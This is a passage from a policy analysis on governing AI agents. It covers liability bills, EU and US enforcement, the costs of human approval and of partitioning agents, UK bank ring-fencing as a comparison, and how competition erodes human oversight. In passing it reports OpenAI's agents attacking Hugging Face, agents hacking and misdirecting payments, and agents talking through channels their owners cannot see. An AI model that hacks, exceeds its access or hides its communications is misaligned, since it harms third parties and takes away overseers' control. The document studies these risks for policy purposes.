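The main duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will not apply before December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate rule for systems that public authorities use. A private employer could therefore keep using an older tool for years without those duties applying.

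### Enforcement in the United States

Federal enforcement so far relies on general laws. Reuters reported in September 2026 that an official had confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and both Ohm and Aaron Rieke, a former commission official, think this power could cover harm by AI agents. The commission might, for example, be able to act against a company that promised isolated testing and did not provide it.

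The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. President Trump called it "morally binding". In the deterrence formula, *F* is zero, except for any damage to a company's reputation.

Congress has several bills that would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Main provision | Legal force | Stage reached |
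|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for agent security, logs and inventories | Voluntary for most organisations, with pressure on federal contractors to comply | Introduced in the House in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow or shut down the most powerful systems | Mandatory for their developers | Introduced in the House in July |
| Secure AI Development Act | Framework for testing models before deployment | Incident reporting would be voluntary | Introduced in the Senate in July |
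| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for hacking by agents | Civil and criminal penalties | Announced in the Senate in October |

The AI Agent Accountability Act deals with a weakness in existing hacking law, which often requires proof that a person intended the offence. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, appears to have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they did not take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could sue.

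The part about developers is clearer than the part about operators. A company that tests a model's ability to hack has reason to know about that ability, so a court would mainly have to decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable. For operators, a court would have to decide what it means for an agent, rather than a person, to be reckless. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply if the payments company's agent sent money to a fraudster through a valid bank account.

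Civil liability could fill some of the gap. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a recognised injury. Keith reports in *Panel* (2026) that lawyers at an October discussion also considered product liability, which applies when a product is defective or lacks proper warnings. Ohm would make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. This would help outsiders who cannot see how a developer designed its tests, but it could make a careful developer pay for harm it had no practical way to prevent.

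Contracts can shift the cost of an AI's mistakes to someone with less control over it. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the payments company had signed such terms and a fault in the model sent £24,000 to the wrong account, the company would probably bear the loss. Such terms do not normally bind anyone who is not a party to the contract, so a supplier or hacked company might still be able to sue the provider.

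Some US banks hold customers responsible when an outside AI agent that the customer has let into their account makes an unauthorised transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to tell senators who should pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier argued that AI developers should be liable for what they build.

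Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The October panel discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Insurance would help victims of a very large accident, but it would encourage safety only if insurers could identify careless developers and charge them more. To do that, insurers would need the same audits and incident reports that a regulator needs.

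### Limits of jurisdiction

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot shut down those copies, and revoking a certificate would not delete them. Users can also remove a model's safety training. Keith reports that if several parties have modified a model before it causes harm, a court may struggle to decide which of them is responsible.

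The EU relaxes some documentation duties for open models, but does not exempt those that pose systemic risks. It can therefore check the original developer's evaluations of those models, but not what every user does with them afterwards. A regulator could still supervise the companies that deploy these models and the services where the models act. A bank, for example, can refuse an uncertified payment agent whether its model is open or closed.

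Supporters of open models say outsiders can inspect them and use them for defence. According to Lau and colleagues, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to contain the July attack. Restricting open models could therefore remove a tool that victims of attacks need.

A foreign company may have no office or assets in the country where its agent does harm. The EU relies mainly on controlling access to its market. The AI Act applies to any company that sells there, wherever it is based, which is why the August requests reached Chinese developers. The EU has little power over a company that sells nothing there, and enforcement can turn into a diplomatic dispute. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase those tensions.

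Military systems often fall outside civilian rules. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A US defence bill, which the House passed by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, would create a programme within the Pentagon for reporting AI incidents and would protect whistleblowers. The reports would go to the department that uses the systems, so outsiders would still depend on it to disclose its own failures.

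## What the rules cost and how competition weakens them

A company deciding whether to break a rule compares the likely fine with what it would save. Skipping human approval mostly saves wages. If the payments company had people approve all 10,000 of its daily payments, at three minutes per payment, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, or about 72 people working seven hours each.

### The price of human approval

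The £2 assumed earlier for a five-minute check comes to £24 an hour. At that rate, reviewing every payment would cost £12,000 a day, or £1.20 a payment. The gate the company chose needs nearly 22 hours of work a day, which costs about £520, or about 5p a payment when spread over all payments.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on what it prevents. The earlier comparison of prevented losses with wrongly stopped actions left out the approver's wages. If *c* is the cost of one review, *L* the loss from a bad action and *G* the cost of wrongly refusing a good one, review pays when

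*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

If we ignore wrong refusals for now, and a review costs $5, one action in 1,000 is bad, and approvers catch 70% of the bad ones, then *L* must exceed 5 / (0.001 × 0.7), or about $7,100. This threshold depends heavily on how attentive the approvers are and which actions they review.

| What people review | Share that is bad | Share of bad actions caught | Loss above which a $5 review pays |
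|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, attentively | 1 in 1,000 | 70% | $7,100 |
| Everything, as inattentively as Anthropic's paid testers | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | $36,800 |
| Only what a selective gate holds | 1 in 40 | 70% | $290 |

Wrong refusals matter little if they are cheap to correct. With *f* at 1% and a cost of $20 per wrong refusal, the first threshold rises only to about $7,400. If each one cost the company $1,000 in lost business, the threshold would be about $21,400.

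The payments that match the company's records average about £2,200. If its ten bad payments a day were that size and it recovered nothing, it would lose £22,000 a day. Approvers who caught 70% of them would save £15,400 for £12,000 in wages, so reviewing every payment would save slightly more than it cost. If they caught only 13.6%, they would save about £3,000 for the same wages.

McKinsey estimates in *Where AI agents pay off* that human oversight already makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent. Tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, make up 20–25%. The consultancy's estimate covers only one type of agent and leaves out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure. Tokens make up a larger share of costs in work such as writing code.

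Human review can account for a large share of the cost of using an AI agent even when the total cost is low. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. In its illustrative example, the total cost per customer still falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

But oversight's share of costs makes it an obvious place to cut, and cheaper models will make it more obvious. If oversight is 75% of variable costs and tokens are 25%, a 90% fall in token prices raises oversight's share to 97%, even if spending on oversight stays the same. Managers are already looking for savings. McKinsey's *Is that AI agent worth it?* reports that 93% of respondents to one survey had exceeded their AI budgets, and that a fifth of respondents to another said their organisations had restricted the use of AI because of its running costs.

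McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person, and to simplify the reviews that remain. The payments company did this sensibly when it matched payments to a supplier register. A company could also reduce the number of cases by raising its threshold for human review until none were left in the queue. Both methods would reduce the wage bill, and they would look the same in the accounts until a large bad payment went through.

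Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls, and that the industry should collect evidence on where reviewers change the outcome and where they only add delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. His company sells software to businesses that are automating, but the break-even rule also supports selective review.

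### What a partition costs

Separating AI agents costs less in wages than having people approve every action, but it limits what the company can do. Part of the cost comes from duplication, because each agent needs its own machine, credentials and updates, which someone has to maintain.

The effect of losing information is harder to measure. Suppose an invoice for £4,200 offers a 2% discount for payment within ten days. The invoice-reading agent can pass on only an order number, an amount and an account number, so the company misses a saving of £84. The company could add a field for discounts, but the next supplier may write that half the goods were faulty and that a corrected invoice will follow. Allowing free text would let the agent pass on such details, but it would also reopen the route that the partition was meant to close. CaMeL's strict separation likewise left many ordinary tasks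 unfinished.

The company also loses interoperability, the ability of its systems to work directly with other people's. For example, the partition prevents a supplier's agent from querying the preparing agent about why a payment is late, unless the company builds and checks a route for such queries. The company has to do the same for every new software product, which makes changing suppliers more expensive.

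In return, separation may be easier to enforce than good behaviour. Sitaraman and Narechania make this argument about splitting up companies' lines of business in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator only has to establish that a company is in a forbidden business, whereas enforcing a rule that requires fair treatment of competitors means monitoring the company's conduct. The advantage is smaller for AI agents, because two agents can communicate through a channel that even their owner does not know about, while a cloud company cannot easily hide that it sells AI models.

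### Britain's ring-fenced banks

The UK has estimated the cost of a comparable boundary inside its largest banks. Since January 2019, these banks have had to separate ordinary customers' deposits from investment banking by keeping them in a legally separate company, called a ring-fenced bank. If the investment banking side fails, customers should still be able to withdraw money and make payments. The five banking groups with ring-fenced banks are Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

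Before the law passed, HM Treasury's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill* (2013) put the cost to banks at £1.5 billion to £4 billion a year, plus £0.5 billion to £3 billion for the initial reorganisation. The yearly cost had three parts:

| Yearly cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capital | £1.3 billion | £2.6 billion |
| More expensive funding | £70 million | £890 million |
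| Operations, such as separate IT systems | £150 million | £530 million |

Capital and funding costs arise because investors and regulators treat two banks differently from one. A partition between AI agents has no close equivalent to these costs, so operating costs are the useful comparison.

An independent review led by Keith Skeoch collected new data from the banks in 2022 and estimated operational costs of £0.5 billion a year, near the top of the 2013 range. In *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, converts this to £570 million at current prices. It also reports that the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses were £24.7 billion in 2025, so the separation adds roughly 2% to their running costs.

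The benefits are much less certain. The Treasury estimated that the whole bill, which also put insured depositors ahead of other creditors when a bank fails, would cost the economy £0.4 billion to £1.9 billion a year and bring a benefit of £7.1 billion. It calculated the benefit by assuming that future crises would be 10% less likely and 15% less severe. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2014), which scrutinises such assessments, updated the cost to up to £2.2 billion and noted that the cost figures came from modelling by the affected banks, which had a reason not to underestimate them. Even at £2.2 billion, the reform would pay for itself if it delivered a third of the assumed benefit, but banking crises are too rare for anyone to confirm that it does.

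Skeoch's review found that ring-fencing had made the big retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, used resilience as an argument against the rules. In its *Response to HMT's consultation on near-term reforms to the ring-fencing regime* (2023), it pointed out that the financial system had withstood the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, and reported that a significant majority of its members wanted the rules removed. When a safeguard is meant for rare disasters, its opponents can make this argument in any year without one.

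In May 2026 the government decided to keep ring-fencing but loosen it. Under plans in HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), ring-fenced banks could do some otherwise forbidden business, up to 10% of their credit-risk-weighted assets. This is meant to help growing companies, which currently have to move to the part of the banking group outside the ring-fence, or to another lender, if they need a product their ring-fenced bank may not sell. Between 2010 and 2019, retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than borrowing on wholesale markets. If a lender outside the ring-fence passed on that whole difference, a £1 million loan would cost £7,000 more a year.

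The Prudential Regulation Authority also proposes to delete a rule that restricts a ring-fenced bank's use of services from the rest of its group. The rule has led some banks to duplicate IT and personnel departments. The authority estimates that deleting it would save £28 million to £170 million a year, at most 0.7% of administrative expenses. The estimate is rough because the banks supplied no figures and the authority used an older Treasury range, which is higher than the one in the July 2013 assessment.

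The authority's reasons are more useful than its estimate. The rule covers every service, however trivial, while newer rules protect only critical services and let banks protect them through contracts that survive the failure of another part of the group. An AI partition could be similarly selective. The payments company needs strict separation around its bank key, but its agents could probably share a read-only calendar of public holidays.

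### The price of disclosure

Storing records is cheap. If each payment added 50 kilobytes to the audit log, a year's records would take up about 180 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The expense is in paying people to test the system, write the documents and answer questions about them.

Two consultancies and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, produced the most detailed early estimates in a 2021 study for the European Commission. They estimated what the proposed AI Act's requirements would cost for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. Disclosure would cost about €8,000, made up of €4,390 for documentation and record-keeping and €3,627 for information for users. Human oversight would cost €7,764, and all the requirements together €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. These figures assume that the company was not already meeting any of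 the requirements. They also predate the Act's final text and today's AI agents.

One critic of the proposal, the Center for Data Innovation, calculated in 2021 that a small business deploying a high-risk system could face much higher costs, of up to €400,000. The center is part of a think tank that technology companies help to fund. Most of the €400,000 was for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking the company's own work, which the Brussels study had priced at €193,000 to €330,000. The Brussels researchers replied that many companies already have one. Both sides used the same data, so they disagreed largely about how much a typical company would already have in place.

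Overlapping rules raise compliance costs. Banks told the Treasury that some ring-fencing reports duplicate others, and AI developers that sell in California, New York and the EU will have to describe similar safety work to three authorities. A common format would save money without reducing disclosure.

### How competition wears down human control

A company's own break-even point differs from society's when other people bear part of the loss. If the company bears only a share *s*, and wrong refusals are again left aside, it gains from review when

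*s* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

With the earlier figures and *s* at 20%, *L* must exceed about $35,700 instead of $7,100. For losses between those amounts, review would save more than it costs, but a company that paid for it would be worse off than a competitor that did not. The competitor could charge less and take the first company's customers.

A company's incentive to drop human approval depends on how many payments need it. A competitor with no approval could undercut the payments company by 5p a payment if the company reviewed only some payments, or by £1.20 if it reviewed them all. The competitor could also pay suppliers immediately, while the company's larger payments waited for an approver. Selective approval is therefore much more likely than full review to survive in a competitive market.

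States face even stronger competitive pressure to abandon human authorisation. If a missile takes a few minutes to arrive, a country whose air defences wait for human approval may lose to one whose defences do not. Each side also has a reason to drop the requirement if it suspects the other already has. Neither can easily check, because an army can switch off the approval step as soon as inspectors leave.

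Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such pressures could end human control over society without a sudden leap in AI or any system trying to seize power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70% of GDP. Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials to cooperate.

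As AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, this dependence weakens. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and investors favour the faster companies. People could try to protect their position through the law, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the next one harder to resist, so Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent even if nobody chose it.

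They also expect companies to stop investing in human skills before AI has fully replaced those skills. If the payments company stopped training junior accountants because it expected to automate their work, in ten years it might have nobody on staff who could recognise a suspicious invoice. That would lower *d* even though the approval gate was still in place.

The argument rests on plausible mechanisms that it does not measure, and some are weaker than others. It treats oversight mainly as a handicap, but a company that bears its own losses may do better with a gate, as the payments company does, and competition would then favour caution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Accidents can interrupt it, at least briefly, as when OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.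 But a pause at one company does not stop its competitors, and progress could resume long before anyone had rebuilt the lost skills.

### Expensive safeguards that have lasted

Aviation, finance and nuclear power are competitive or under constant pressure to cut costs, yet all three have kept expensive safeguards for decades. Airliners still carry two pilots, although software does much of the flying. Airlines would save money with one, and manufacturers have studied leaving a single pilot at the controls for part of a long flight. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as the current arrangement, so the two-pilot rule stayed in place.

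| Safeguard | Can a competitor avoid it? | How a failure comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots in an airliner | No, because airlines need a licence to operate | A crash or near miss, which independent investigators examine |
| Licensed operators at nuclear plants | No, because a plant cannot run without a licence | An accident, which can affect the whole industry |
| Ring-fencing of UK banks | Partly, because smaller and foreign banks may fall outside it | A bank failure, perhaps decades after the rule began |
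| Human approval of an AI agent's actions | Usually, because few laws require it | A wrong payment or email that may go unnoticed |

Licensing does much to stop competition from weakening safeguards, because a company that drops a required safeguard can no longer trade. Sitaraman and Narechania list safety as one of the main reasons for restricting entry to a market, with pilots, airlines and nuclear plants as their examples. Ring-fencing applies less evenly between countries. EY's *Re-shaping the ring-fence* (2026) reports that many banks complain of stricter rules in the UK than abroad, and that such concerns lead to pressure for larger reforms.

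Rules also hold up better under competition if companies suffer from one another's failures. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have closed them all. AI companies may be moving towards a similar position, as the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers, including OpenAI.

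Competition has weakened safeguards even in industries where licensing remained in place. When Airbus brought out a more efficient competitor to the Boeing 737, Boeing hurried to update its own aircraft and designed the 737 MAX so that experienced 737 pilots would not need new simulator training. The American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, but only because the failure was impossible to miss.

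Ring-fencing gives some support to both sides. Financial separation, the core of the rule, has survived years of lobbying, and in 2026 the government refused to let banks move funding freely across the fence. But it had already raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion, and it then proposed the 10% allowance. Each change has a reasonable justification, but that would also be true if the safeguard were eroding step by step. One difference from the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is that officials examine and publish each change to ring-fencing, whereas nobody publishes anything when a company raises the limit above which its agents need approval.

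The fence adds about 2% to the banks' administrative expenses, but oversight makes up most of the variable cost of McKinsey's customer service agent, so the pressure to cut oversight is greater. Regulators also have less time to learn which checks work for AI models, which change within months, than for airliners, which stay in service for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that all these safeguards depend on people still being needed. Pilots' unions defend the two-pilot rule, and passengers vote. If AI replaced most workers, the people who defend such rules would have less power, and no historical case can show what would happen then. For the next few years, however, the history is encouraging about rules that bind every competitor, add little burden to each action and cover failures that outsiders can see. Requiring approval for large payments could meet that description, but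 requiring it for every command a coding agent runs could not, and users have already abandoned much of that approval with no law involved.

### Who pays

Companies pay for safeguards first but pass much of the cost on. The Prudential Regulation Authority cites research by Bank of England staff that found UK banks passed about 90% of changes in their marginal costs on to customers. If the payments company did the same, universal review would cost its customers about £1.08 a payment, and the selective gate less than 5p. Suppliers would also wait longer for their money. Without a safeguard, whoever the agent harms bears the loss, and they may never have been a customer.

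Small firms pay more for each action because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose the partition costs £50,000 a year to maintain. A firm that makes 10,000 payments a day, 250 days a year, would pay 2p per payment for it, while a firm that makes 100 a day would pay £2 per payment. In a McKinsey example, an agent that takes on 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises the cost to only $15,000 to $20,000. Some safeguards also need a minimum number of people. A firm with two employees cannot have one person prepare a payment, another approve it and a third change the supplier register.

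Lawmakers often respond by exempting smaller firms. Ring-fencing applies only to banks with more than £35 billion of core deposits, and California's SB 53 exempts lower-revenue developers from its main duties. Such thresholds protect small firms but can discourage them from growing. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects that deleting its rule on shared services would remove an obstacle for banks approaching the threshold.

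Small firms could instead buy a ready-made gate and partition from their bank or software supplier, which would spread the fixed cost over thousands of customers. But a flaw in that product would affect all of them at once. Small firms would also depend more on a few large suppliers, and Sitaraman and Narechania recommend interoperability rules because of this concern.

Exempting firms by size also takes little account of how much harm their agents can do. A small shop's payment agent can lose roughly what is in the shop's account. A two-person software company's coding agent may be able to publish an update that runs on thousands of other companies' computers, and if the update were harmful, those companies would bear nearly all of the loss.
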